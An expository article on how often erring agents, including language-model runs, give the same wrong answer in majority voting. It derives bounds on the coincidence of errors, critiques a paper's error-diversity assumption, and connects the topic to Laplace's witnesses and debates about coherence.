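# Error diversity in voting: how likely several wrong agents are to give the same wrong answer

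## What does it mean to assume that wrong answers do not coincide?

In voting, error diversity is the assumption that agents that get a question wrong seldom give the same wrong answer. An agent can be a person, a computer program, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) or a single run of such a model, since a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. Someone who doubts any single agent can ask several and take the most common answer. Wrong answers do little harm if they differ, because none of them gets many votes, but a wrong answer that enough agents share can win.

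The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about pooling fallible judgments in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. Suppose that voters choose between two alternatives, that each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and that they err independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three voters is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time.

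Software engineers adopted the scheme in the 1970s under the name N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting routine compares the outputs. A single language model can take the place of the teams. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 answers to each question from one model and kept the most common. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

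Both uses allow more than Condorcet's two alternatives. With two alternatives, there is only one wrong answer, so all voters who are wrong give the same answer. A sum or a program's output can be wrong in many ways, so it matters whether the voters who are wrong give the same wrong answer.

### Five agents and an invoice

Suppose five agents read the total off an invoice. The correct total is $4,310, and three of the agents get it wrong. The *output space* is the set of answers that the voter (the person or routine that counts the votes) treats as different. It contains r answers, of which r − 1 are wrong. The *error rate*, e, is the probability that a given agent is wrong.

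In one version of the story, the three wrong agents make different mistakes. One swaps two digits and reports $4,130, another misreads a 3 as an 8 and reports $4,810, and the third copies the pre-tax figure, $3,980. The right total, $4,310, has two votes, and each wrong total has one. The right total therefore has a *plurality* (more votes than any other answer) but not a *majority* (more than half the votes), so a voter that requires only a plurality returns $4,310, while one that requires a majority returns no answer.

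In the other version, all three copy the figure before tax. The number of agents that erred is the same as before, but $3,980 now has three votes out of five and wins under either rule.

The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome, and the rules are not named consistently. Wang and colleagues call their rule a majority vote, but their formula picks the most frequent answer, which is a plurality vote. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, give an example with eleven programs and three possible outputs, in which five programs are right and the other six split three and three. A voter that requires six matching outputs declares a failure, while a plurality voter gets the right answer. They also objected that earlier reliability models treated agreement among programs as correctness. *When Does Consensus Mean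 Correctness?* (2026) proves the point behind the invoice story, that when the most common answer is wrong, the rate of agreement is just the share of that one wrong answer, so errors scattered over many answers cannot produce a wrong result with high agreement.

### Erring together and erring alike

People often confuse whether agents err on the same tasks with whether two agents that err on the same task give the same wrong answer.

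*Independence of errors* means that one agent being wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong. It concerns only whether agents err, and the usual measure of departures from it is the error correlation, ρ, which is zero under independence. *Error diversity* concerns which wrong answers agents give. Its natural measure is the *coincidence rate*, c, which is the probability that two agents give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong.

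Either property can hold without the other. The table shows how many identical wrong totals to expect from two agents that each misread 200 of 1,000 invoices.

| | Joint errors seldom match (c = 0.05) | Joint errors usually match (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors:** both wrong on 40 invoices | 2 identical wrong totals. Each agent slips at random and in its own way. | 36 identical wrong totals. The slips are random, but a slip nearly always means copying the figure before tax. |
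| **Fully dependent errors:** both wrong on the same 200 invoices | 10 identical wrong totals. Blurred scans defeat both agents, and each guesses different digits. | 180 identical wrong totals. An odd layout leads both agents to the figure before tax. |

Two agents that fail independently but tend to make the same mistake produce more identical wrong totals (36) than two agents that always fail together but tend to make different mistakes (10). Knowing that errors are independent therefore doesn't tell us how often wrong answers will match. In their model, McAllister and colleagues assumed that programs fail independently and added the separate simplification that a failing program is equally likely to give any of the wrong outputs.

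Common statistics tend not to separate giving the same wrong answer from giving different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that "error consistency", a popular way to compare two models, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that are always wrong but never give the same answer are therefore rated perfectly consistent. The ordinary correlation of errors has the same limitation, because it treats each answer only as right or wrong.

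Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare two systems' errors to those of two students on a multiple-choice exam. A teacher learns something from which questions both students got wrong. If they also keep choosing the same wrong options, the teacher may suspect a shared misunderstanding or a badly worded question. The paper's measure takes the items that both systems got wrong, finds the share on which they gave the same wrong answer, and corrects that share for chance. The uncorrected share is an estimate of c.

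Shared circumstances can damage both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that voters who never influence each other may still have correlated votes, because they look at the same evidence. A blurred scan, for example, makes all five agents more likely to err even if none of them sees another's answer. Their errors will match if the blur makes a 3 look convincingly like an 8, but may not if it leaves the digit illegible.

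### The assumption in the Six Sigma Agent paper

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) quantify error diversity in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work at Lyzr, which sells a platform for AI agents, and propose a voting system meant to make language models dependable enough for invoices, support tickets and contracts. The title refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities, which they report meeting.

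The system first splits a job into small tasks, each with a single correct, checkable output. It runs each task five times, using one model or several (the paper's trials used GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash). It then groups the five answers by similarity of meaning and counts the answers in each group. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the best answer from that group and the job continues. If not, the system draws four more answers and counts again, up to a limit of thirteen answers. At that limit, the largest group wins whatever its share.

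In the invoice example, if the three wrong totals all differ, the largest group is the two correct votes out of five. Under this rule the system then collects more answers, although a plurality vote would already have picked the correct total. If the three wrong totals are identical, they make up exactly 60% of the votes, and the system accepts the wrong total without further sampling.

The paper's case studies seem to follow a stricter rule than its algorithm. In one, five agents check an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract, and one of them adds up a column wrongly. Despite the 4–1 vote, the system draws four more answers, and the final vote is 8–1. A stricter rule would at least draw more answers after a 3–2 vote, but it could not catch a mistake that all five agents make.

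Patel and colleagues rest their analysis on three assumptions. In the notation used above they are:

- **Independence.** Separate runs of a model with different random seeds err independently, so that two given runs are both wrong with probability e².
- **Bounded error.** The error rate on each task is below one half. Where a task fails this test, they advise splitting it further or giving it to a more capable model.
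- **Error diversity.** Agents that get a task wrong "do not systematically converge on the same incorrect answer". In symbols, if k of them are wrong, P(all k wrong answers are identical) ≤ 1/(r − 1).

The paper describes the bounded-error condition as doing better than random guessing, which is correct only when there are two possible answers. A random guess among a hundred totals is wrong 99% of the time. The diversity bound, which limits the chance that the errors all match, also depends on the number of possible answers. The limit is 10% with eleven possible answers. With two it is 100%, which is no restriction, because errors must match when there is only one wrong answer. The paper does not derive the bound.

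The other parts of the assumption also have little support. For independence, Patel and colleagues cite different random seeds and the randomness of sampling. These prevent one run from influencing another, but all the runs still read the same invoice and instructions, and they often come from the same model. Patel and colleagues measured some correlation even between different model families (ρ of about 0.08), and more within one family. These figures are evidence only about independence, because the paper calculates ρ from whether each agent errs and ignores what it answers.

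They cite the self-consistency work for diversity. But Wang and colleagues hypothesized that faulty reasoning agrees on an answer less often than sound reasoning does. Their accuracy gains fit this hypothesis, since the right answer often won the vote. The gains do not measure how often two wrong answers matched.

Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct an error that all agents share, and that the diversity assumption could fail, for example, because of flaws in shared training data. They report that in their tests the vote failed only on tasks that were ambiguous or required specialist knowledge none of the agents had. They take this as confirmation of the assumption, but if the agents settled on the same wrong answer on those tasks, the assumption was false there.

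### Who decides that two answers are the same?

All of this assumes that the voter can tell whether two answers match. In the self-consistency experiments on arithmetic, a short routine took the first number after "The answer is", and two answers matched if their numbers were equal. Wang and colleagues noted that their method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, and that extending it to free text would require a measure of whether two answers agree.

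The Six Sigma Agent merges answers that are similar enough in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the system merges answers whose similarity is at least 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. The aim is sensible, because "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are the same answer, and comparing them character by character would split the votes for it.

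Embedding models are poor at numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave thirteen of them questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, in this case 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which Patel and colleagues give as an example of a model for their system, scored 52.7% on the basic whole-number version. In another test, Deng and colleagues filled in a sentence about a shareholding with each whole number from 1 to 1,000. Using a different embedding model, they found that sentences with consecutive numbers had similarities close to 1.

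They did not try the Six Sigma Agent's threshold on its own embedding model, and bare numbers were easier to tell apart than numbers inside a sentence. Still, if all five agents write "The invoice total is" followed by a figure, the system might put $4,310 and $3,980 in one group and record a unanimous vote. The language model that picks from the winning group, not the vote, would then choose between the two figures. Patel and colleagues say that grouping by similarity preserves their theoretical guarantees, but that holds only if no group mixes right answers with wrong ones.

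Comparing the numbers directly avoids this problem but creates others, which software engineers encountered decades ago. Programs round their results, so a voter has to treat numbers within some tolerance as equal. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) observed that two answers can then each match a third without matching each other. With a tolerance of one cent, $10.01 matches both $10.00 and $10.02, but those two do not match each other, so it is unclear how many different answers there are. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) found a worse case, in which programs compare a rounded number with a cut-off partway through the calculation. The numbers from two correct programs can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and lead to completely different outputs, so a vote can fail even though no program has made a mistake.

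The number of answers a voter distinguishes, r, is partly a design choice. For invoice totals below $100,000, a voter that compares cents distinguishes ten million answers, so the bound 1/(r − 1) is about one in ten million. If it ignores the cents, it distinguishes 100,000 answers and the bound is about one in 100,000. If it checks only whether the total is above some approval limit, it distinguishes two answers and the bound is one. These choices don't change how the agents read the invoice, and those that mistakenly copy the figure before tax still agree with each other.

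## Where does the bound 1/(|Y| − 1) come from, and when does it hold?

The bound that Patel and colleagues state follows from a short calculation about the agents that get a single task wrong. The task has r possible answers, of which r − 1 are wrong. The calculation assumes that an erring agent is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, and that erring agents choose independently, so knowing one agent's wrong answer does not help predict another's.

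The first erring agent gives some wrong answer, and it doesn't matter which. The second gives the same one with probability 1/(r − 1), which is 1/9, or about 11%, if there are ten possible answers. A third erring agent matches the other two with probability 1/9 again, so all three coincide with probability 1/81. Every further agent multiplies the result by the same factor, so for k agents

P(all k wrong answers are identical) = 1/(r − 1)ᵏ⁻¹.

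The bound leaves out the exponent k − 1, but it still holds under these assumptions, because k erring agents can all give the same wrong answer only if the first two do, which happens with probability 1/(r − 1). The bound is exact for two agents and gets looser as k grows. With ten possible answers, the probability that five erring agents all give the same answer is 1/6,561, while the bound is still 1/9.

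The independence used here is between the wrong answers agents give once they have erred, whereas Patel and colleagues' first assumption concerns whether they err. Repeated runs of a single model come close to this independence, because each run draws separately from the same set of probabilities. But changing the random seed doesn't make the wrong answers equally likely. If nine in ten of a model's errors on an invoice come from copying the pre-tax figure, any run that errs has a 90% chance of giving that figure, whatever its seed.

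Pierre-Simon Laplace used the fraction 1/(r − 1) in the early nineteenth century to judge how far to trust witnesses who agree. McAllister and colleagues assumed that all wrong outputs are equally likely and called this the "best case". Goel and colleagues use 1/(r − 1) as the rate at which two unrelated models would give the same wrong answer by chance, and subtract chance agreement from the agreement they observe. In all three cases the fraction describes an idealized situation, but Patel and colleagues turned it into an upper limit for real agents.

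### When some wrong answers are likelier than others

Mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the possible wrong answers. An agent that misreads an invoice for $4,310 is far more likely to report the figure before tax than to report $71,226.08. In one of Patel and colleagues' own case studies, agents had to rate how serious a reported security flaw was, and after nine votes six had said "Critical" and three "High". If "Critical" was right, all three agents that erred gave the same wrong answer. One case proves little, but an agent that slightly misjudges severity will naturally pick the neighboring level. Language models also coincide on multiple-choice tests more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some wrong options may be "closer" to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them.

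To allow for this, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities with which an erring agent gives each of the wrong answers to the task. Together they form the *error distribution*, and they add up to 1. Suppose two erring agents have the same error distribution and choose independently. They both give the first wrong answer with probability q₁ × q₁, both give the second with probability q₂ × q₂, and so on through the list. The coincidence rate is the total:

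c = q₁² + q₂² + … + qᵣ₋₁²

For k agents, each probability is raised to the power k instead of being squared.

Suppose there are ten possible answers and half of all errors go to one wrong answer, while the other eight wrong answers share the rest equally, at 1/16 each. Then the probability that two erring agents give the same wrong answer is c = 1/4 + 8 × 1/256, or about 0.28. If all nine wrong answers were equally likely, c would be 1/9, or about 0.11. The ratio between the two cases grows quickly with the number of erring agents. Three erring agents all give the same wrong answer with probability 0.127, about ten times as often as with equally likely errors, and five do so with probability 0.031, about 200 times as often.

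### Output size sets a floor and no ceiling

Equally likely wrong answers give the lowest coincidence rate that agents with a shared error distribution can have. For two agents this takes only a little algebra. Write each probability as 1/(r − 1) plus a deviation d, which may be positive or negative. The deviations add up to zero, since the probabilities add up to 1. Squaring and summing then gives

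c = 1/(r − 1) + d₁² + d₂² + … + dᵣ₋₁²

Squares are never negative, so c cannot fall below 1/(r − 1), and it equals 1/(r − 1) only if every deviation is zero. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 0.17, which is the difference between 0.11 and 0.28.

The proof for k agents uses Jensen's inequality. When a function curves upward, as xᵏ does for positive x and any k of 2 or more, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The r − 1 probabilities have an average of 1/(r − 1). The average of their kth powers is therefore at least 1/(r − 1)ᵏ. Multiplying by the number of terms, r − 1, gives

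q₁ᵏ + q₂ᵏ + … + qᵣ₋₁ᵏ ≥ 1/(r − 1)ᵏ⁻¹

with equality only if all wrong answers are equally likely.

The coincidence rate c can be as high as 1, however many possible answers there are. It equals 1 when erring agents always give the same wrong answer, because that answer then has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Gradually shifting probability from an even spread to a single answer produces every value of c from 1/(|Y| − 1) to 1.

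The value of c depends mostly on q_max, the probability of the most common wrong answer. The sum of squares includes q_max², so c is at least that large. It is also at most q_max, because replacing one factor in every square with q_max cannot lower the sum, and the remaining factors add up to 1. If 40% of the errors on an invoice consist of copying the figure before tax, c is between 0.16 and 0.40. Increasing the number of possible wrong totals, for example by adding a decimal place, cannot bring c below 0.16 while that share stays at 40%.

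McAllister and colleagues noticed this effect and simulated it with a plurality vote among five programs, each wrong 5% of the time. With four possible outputs and equally likely wrong ones, the vote was right 99.994% of the time. They then raised the number of possible outputs to eleven but made 99.91% of failures produce the same wrong output. The vote was now right 99.884% of the time, the same as for a task with only two possible outputs. It failed about twenty times as often as before, even though there were more possible wrong outputs. They wrote that a fault triggered by many inputs shrinks the output space, and recommended assuming two outputs for a cautious estimate.

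The same mathematics appears in the birthday problem, which is to find how many people it takes before two of them probably share a birthday. The usual answer, 23, assumes that all birthdays are equally likely. *A Generalization of the Birthday Problem* (Fadnavis, 2011) explains why an uneven distribution of birthdays can only make a shared one more likely. In voting, this result applies when some of the erring agents, but not necessarily all, give the same wrong answer. If three agents err and there are nine equally likely wrong answers, at least two of the three match 31% of the time. If half of all errors go to one answer, as in the example above, at least two match 59% of the time.

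There is an exception when only some pairs matter: an uneven distribution of errors can then raise the chance that none of those pairs match. Fadnavis gives an example in which people care only about sharing a birthday with their friends, and one person has four friends who don't know each other. The situation is similar when one agent proposes an answer and four others check it. If all five are wrong and there are only two wrong answers, both equally likely, the chance that no checker repeats the proposer's answer is 6.25%. If 80% of errors go to one of the two answers, the chance rises to 8.3%. Fadnavis proves that an uneven distribution cannot raise this chance in such an arrangement when there are more wrong answers than checkers.

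### What the bound demands

For two erring agents with the same error distribution, the proof shows that the coincidence rate is at least 1/(r − 1), whereas Patel and colleagues assume that it is at most 1/(r − 1). Both can be true only if the rate is exactly 1/(r − 1), so the assumption holds only when every wrong answer is equally likely.

For larger groups, the bound can hold even when some wrong answers are much more common than others. With ten possible answers, it is 1/9 for three agents too, although equally likely errors would all coincide only once in 81 cases. The bound can therefore still hold when one wrong answer accounts for about 48% of errors. The table gives the largest share a single wrong answer can have before the bound fails, if the remaining errors are spread evenly over the other wrong answers.

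| Erring agents (k) | 3 possible answers | 10 possible answers | 10 million possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 79% | 48% | 0.46% |
| 5 | 87% | 64% | 4% |
| 7 | 91% | 73% | 10% |

The table leaves out tasks with two possible answers, for which the bound is no restriction.

The bound is easier to satisfy when more agents err, as each column shows. In the example where half the errors go to one answer, the probability that all the erring agents give the same wrong answer is 0.28 for two agents and 0.127 for three, both above the bound of 0.111. With four or more, the probability falls below the bound, although each agent's distribution of errors is unchanged. So a group of five can satisfy the bound even when every pair of its members violates it.

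Across a row, the bound becomes harder to satisfy as the number of possible answers grows. This matters more in practice, because a large output space looks reassuring. For invoice totals compared to the cent, the bound is about one in ten million. Suppose only 10% of the errors on an invoice come from copying the figure before tax. Three erring agents then all report that figure at least one time in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the bound. For free text, where the number of possible answers has no natural limit, the bound is practically zero, so the assumption is effectively that two agents never make the same mistake.

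Patel and colleagues state the assumption for "k erring agents" and do not exclude k = 2. If it is meant to cover pairs, and the agents share an error distribution, it is equivalent to assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. The stronger result 1/(r − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ would then follow, making the weaker one unnecessary. If it is meant to cover only larger groups, it can hold even when half or more of the errors are the same wrong answer.

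### The effective number of wrong answers

Because r is a poor measure of how often errors coincide, it helps to also report the *effective number of wrong answers*, 1/c. This is how many wrong answers there would have to be for two erring agents to coincide with probability c if each picked one at random. In the example with ten possible answers, nine are wrong, but c is 0.28, so the effective number is about 3.6.

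In McAllister and colleagues' simulation with eleven outputs, the effective number of wrong answers is 1.002 out of ten. In the invoice example, where 40% of errors are the pre-tax figure, it is at most 6.25 out of almost ten million.

Ecologists have long used the same quantity. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed the sum of squared proportions as a measure of how concentrated a population is in a few groups, such as species. He interpreted it as the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same group, and noted that it can take any value from 1/Z to 1, where Z is the number of groups. If the individuals are errors and the groups are the |Y| − 1 wrong answers, the probability that two errors match is at least 1/(|Y| − 1) and can be as high as 1. Economists use the same sum to measure whether a few firms dominate a market, and political scientists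 use its inverse to count the effective number of parties.

Simpson also showed how to estimate the quantity from a sample, such as many runs of a model on one question. The estimate is the fraction of pairs of wrong answers that match. Suppose that 40 runs produce ten wrong answers, of which six are the same, two others match each other, and the last two match nothing else. Ten wrong answers form 45 pairs, of which 15 match within the group of six and one within the group of two, so the estimate is 16/45, or about 0.36. Squaring the shares and adding them would give 0.42. That method gives too high an estimate on average because it counts each answer as matching itself.

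Such estimates are imprecise when errors are few. In the distribution where half the errors go to one of nine wrong answers, the true value is 0.28. By Simpson's variance formula, an estimate from ten errors then has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which falls to about 0.04 with a hundred errors. A model that is wrong 5% of the time on a question needs about 2,000 runs to produce a hundred errors.

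Extrapolating from the coincidence rate of pairs as if all wrong answers were equally likely also understates how often larger groups coincide. With 3.56 equally likely wrong answers, three erring agents would all match with probability 0.28², or 0.079. In the example, the probability is 0.127, which corresponds to only 2.8 equally likely answers. For five erring agents the corresponding number is 2.4, and as the number of agents k increases it approaches 1/q_max, which is 2, because almost every unanimous error in a large group is the most likely wrong answer.

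Information theory has a name for this family of numbers. The *Rényi entropy* of order k, after the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, is

Hₖ = log(q₁ᵏ + q₂ᵏ + … + qᵣ₋₁ᵏ) / (1 − k)

and it is the logarithm of the effective number for k agents. For k = 2 it is also known as collision entropy. In the example, it is 1.83 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for nine equally likely wrong answers. Rényi entropy never increases with k, which is the general reason why the effective number for pairs is too optimistic for bigger groups.

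### Agents with different habits

So far, all agents have had the same error distribution, which suits repeated runs of one model. Different models, or people with different training, may favor different mistakes. Let one agent give the wrong answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and another with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on. If they choose independently, the coincidence rate is a sum of products:

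c = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qᵣ₋₁sᵣ₋₁

Once there are at least two wrong answers, c can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the number of possible answers no longer limits it. For example, c is 1 if both agents' errors always consist of copying the figure before tax. If one agent's errors are always of that kind and the other's always consist of swapping two digits, c is 0, unless the two mistakes happen to give the same total.

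Intermediate cases are more realistic. With ten possible answers, two agents might each give a favorite wrong answer half the time when they err and otherwise pick evenly among the other eight wrong answers. If they have the same favorite, c is 0.28, as before. If they have different favorites, c is 0.09, which is below the minimum of 0.11 for agents with a shared distribution. If just one of the agents picks evenly among all nine wrong answers, c is exactly 1/9 whatever the other does, because that agent has a 1/9 chance of matching any wrong answer the other gives. The bound therefore holds for any group that contains one such agent, provided it chooses independently of the others.

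On a given task, c for two different agents is at most the average of the rates that each agent would have with a copy of itself. This follows from expanding the sum of the squared differences between q and s, which cannot be negative. Mixing agents may not reduce coincidence at all, though, since two models from different companies can have the same most common wrong answer. It also can't prevent matching errors when more agents err than there are wrong answers. With two wrong answers, for example, three erring agents must include at least one matching pair.

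Goel and colleagues use a sum of products to compare language models, but their sum includes the right answer. For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products. They then average these sums over the questions. Comparing only the models' preferred answers can miss how often they would agree. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their preferred answers differ, but if both models drew their answers at random from these probabilities, they would agree about half the time.

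### Why the errors must be counted task by task

All these formulas apply to a single task. Pooling wrong answers from many tasks and checking whether they spread evenly can hide nearly all of the coincidence.

A test has four multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. On every question, 90% of the errors go to a favorite wrong option and 5% go to each of the other two. The table shows where 100 errors on each question would fall.

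| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | correct | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Question 2 | 5 | correct | 90 | 5 |
| Question 3 | 5 | 5 | correct | 90 |
| Question 4 | 90 | 5 | 5 | correct |
| **All wrong answers** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two agents that miss the same question give the same wrong answer with probability 0.9² + 2 × 0.05², or about 0.82. But the totals in the bottom row are equal, so someone who saw only those might conclude that the agents guess at random when they don't know the answer. The sum of squares for the totals is 0.25, which is even below 1/3, the lowest value possible for agents with a shared distribution on a question with three wrong options.

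Whenever the pooled questions have equal numbers of errors, the pooled sum of squares is at most the average coincidence rate of the individual questions. This is because, by the inequality from the proof above, the square of each letter's average share is at most the average of its squared shares. The pooled sum equals the average rate only if the errors have the same distribution over the letters on every question.

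Option letters are arbitrary because, as Goel and colleagues point out, an examiner can shuffle the options without changing the question. "B" on one question therefore has nothing to do with "B" on another. Goel and colleagues therefore assume an even spread when they calculate chance agreement, whereas statistics designed for fixed categories, such as Cohen's kappa, estimate the spread from how often each model picks each letter. The chance rate also has to be calculated from the number of options on each question. One of Kim and colleagues' two sets of multiple-choice questions has three to ten options per question, so they averaged 1/(options − 1) over the questions and got 0.127, slightly more than the 1/9 that would apply if every question had ten.

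*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) suggests how strong the favorites can be. It tested fifteen language models on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not explain how this average was calculated. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100% agreement, which would inflate the result. The paper traces some shared mistakes to questions whose right option was "none of the above" or "both", where the models tended to choose a concrete, plausible-looking option instead. All fifteen missed a question about the composition of Congress for which "none" was correct.

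Even when c is known for each task, a plain average over tasks can be misleading, because most joint errors come from the tasks on which agents often err together. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 invoices are clean. Agents misread these 2% of the time, and two agents that misread the same one report the same wrong total 1% of the time. The other 100 have an odd layout. Agents misread these 60% of the time, and two agents that misread the same one report the same wrong total 90% of the time. The average of c over all 1,000 invoices is about 0.10. But if two agents err independently on each invoice, on average they will both misread fewer than one of the clean invoices and 36 of the odd ones, so their wrong totals will match on about 89% of the invoices they both misread.

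## What does agreement between agents show about the truth?

When two agents give the same answer, they may both be right, or they may both have made the same mistake. How far to trust their answer depends on how often agents make the same mistake, which in turn depends on the coincidence rate. Mathematicians studied this problem, with witnesses in place of agents, long before anyone built a voting system.

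### Laplace's two witnesses

Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his *Théorie analytique des probabilités*, imagined an urn that contains n numbered tickets. Someone draws one ticket, and two witnesses both report the same number, say 79. To keep the problem simple, he supposed that both witnesses saw the ticket correctly, so that any false report is a lie. If each witness lies with probability e, they can both say "79" in two ways:

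- **Both tell the truth.** Ticket 79 came out, which has probability 1/n, and neither witness lies, which has probability (1 − e)². The product is (1 − e)²/n.
- **Both lie.** Another ticket came out, which has probability (n − 1)/n, and both witnesses lie, which has probability e². Each then happens to choose 79 from the n − 1 tickets still in the urn, which has probability 1/(n − 1)² for the pair. The product is e²/(n(n − 1)).

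The probability that ticket 79 really came out is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

P(79 came out | both say 79) = (1 − e)² / ((1 − e)² + e²/(n − 1))

If each witness lies 40% of the time, the probability that two witnesses who name the same ticket are right is 0.69 with two tickets, 0.95 with ten and 0.9996 with a thousand. Laplace thought this matched common sense, since two liars are unlikely to name the same ticket when there are many to choose from. If the two witnesses instead name different tickets out of a thousand, his method gives each of those tickets a probability of 37.5% and leaves 25% for the possibility that both witnesses lied.

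He had two reservations. First, some tickets may be easier to mistake for the drawn ticket because they resemble it more, and a liar may have a motive for naming a particular ticket. He thought such details would be very hard to fit into a formula. Second, the liars may have heard each other, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### The formula for any two agents

The coincidence rate c takes care of the first reservation. Suppose that two agents err independently, each with error rate e. They are both right with probability (1 − e)², and they agree on a wrong answer with probability e²c. There is no other way for them to agree, so

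P(right | agree) = (1 − e)² / ((1 − e)² + e²c)

Laplace's result is the special case in which c is 1/(n − 1), its lowest value for agents with a shared error distribution. The table shows the results for higher values of c.

| Probability that one agent alone is right | c = 1 | c = 0.6 | c = 1/999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.999% |
| 60% | 69% | 79% | 99.96% |
| 40% | 31% | 43% | 99.8% |
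| 10% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 92.5% |

When agents are good, the coincidence rate has little effect on the percentage of agreed answers that are right, though it has a large effect on how many errors remain. When agents are poor, that percentage depends mostly on the coincidence rate. Two agents that are each right only 10% of the time are probably right when they agree, if their errors are spread evenly over 999 wrong answers. If their errors always match, they are less likely to be right when they agree than either is alone.

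A little algebra gives the dividing line. Agreement makes an answer more credible than one agent's word only if

1 − e > e × c

The left side is the probability that a second agent repeats the first agent's answer when that answer is right, and the right side is the probability when it is wrong. An agent that is right 40% of the time passes the test only if c is below two thirds.

To quantify Laplace's second reservation, suppose that there are a thousand tickets, that witnesses lie 40% of the time, and that the second witness simply repeats the first one's report in 10% of cases. The probability that they are right when they agree falls from 0.9996 to about 0.91. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers it to 0.989. Adding more tickets to the urn hardly helps, because a copied lie matches however many tickets there are. Similarly, if half of all false reports name one ticket that looks like the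 drawn one, the probability c that two false reports match is at least 0.25, and the witnesses are right at most 90% of the time when they agree.

The formula also needs a fixed error rate, but tasks usually vary in difficulty. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, 900 were clean and 100 had an odd layout that led agents to the same wrong total. Two agents that agree on an odd invoice are right only 33% of the time, compared with 40% for one agent alone. Over the whole batch, about 3.5% of the totals they agree on are wrong. Putting the average error rate and the average coincidence rate into the formula gives 0.07%, about fifty times too low.

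### Can agreement make up for unreliable witnesses?

Philosophers took up the same calculation to explain how people can know anything from sources they can't check. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared memories, which may each be unreliable but fit together, to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement would be very unlikely unless the story were true, because a false story is "one out of so very large a number of equally possible choices" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

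The formula shows that agreement can be strong evidence even when each witness is usually wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 possible stories and each witness tells the true one only 5% of the time. If false witnesses choose evenly among the other 999 stories, two witnesses who agree are right 73% of the time, and three are right 99.3% of the time. But this result depends on the false stories being equally likely. If half of the false witnesses tell the same false story, two witnesses who agree are right only about 1% of the time, even though there are still 1,000 possible stories.

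Lewis also thought that each witness must have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed. In 1985 he defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by resting on beliefs that are credible in themselves. His defense required that agreement could create credibility even when no witness had any alone, and he argued that Lewis's own example of the witnesses showed this was possible, as long as the witnesses were independent.

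Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that this is mathematically impossible, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved a more general version. Much depends on what "independent" means. Olsson calls two witnesses' reports independent if, once the facts are fixed, one report has no further bearing on what the other witness will say. Reports that meet this definition can still be correlated. If Peter is fairly reliable and reports that a suspect is a professional criminal, Helen becomes more likely to report that the suspect has a gun, because Peter's report makes it more likely that the suspect has one. The simpler definition, that one report does not change the probability of the other, isn't enough for the purpose. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent and still be no more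 trustworthy than one.

The proof is short when both witnesses make the same claim. A witness is worthless if their report leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, which means they are as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true. Each report then multiplies the odds of the claim by one, and so do both together. Agents that guess at random are an example. With r equally likely answers, a guesser is right with probability 1/r and repeats another guesser's wrong answer with the same probability. The two sides of the inequality above are therefore equal, and agreement between guessers doesn't make their answer more likely to be right.

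Lewis was therefore right that witnesses need some credibility, but he also claimed that the amount does not matter, which Olsson rejects. With 1,000 possible stories and evenly spread errors, two witnesses who are each right 5% of the time are 73% likely to be right when they agree. Two who are each right 0.2% of the time, which is twice as good as guessing, are only 0.4% likely to be right when they agree. Both pairs agree equally well, so we can't tell from the agreement alone how far to trust it.

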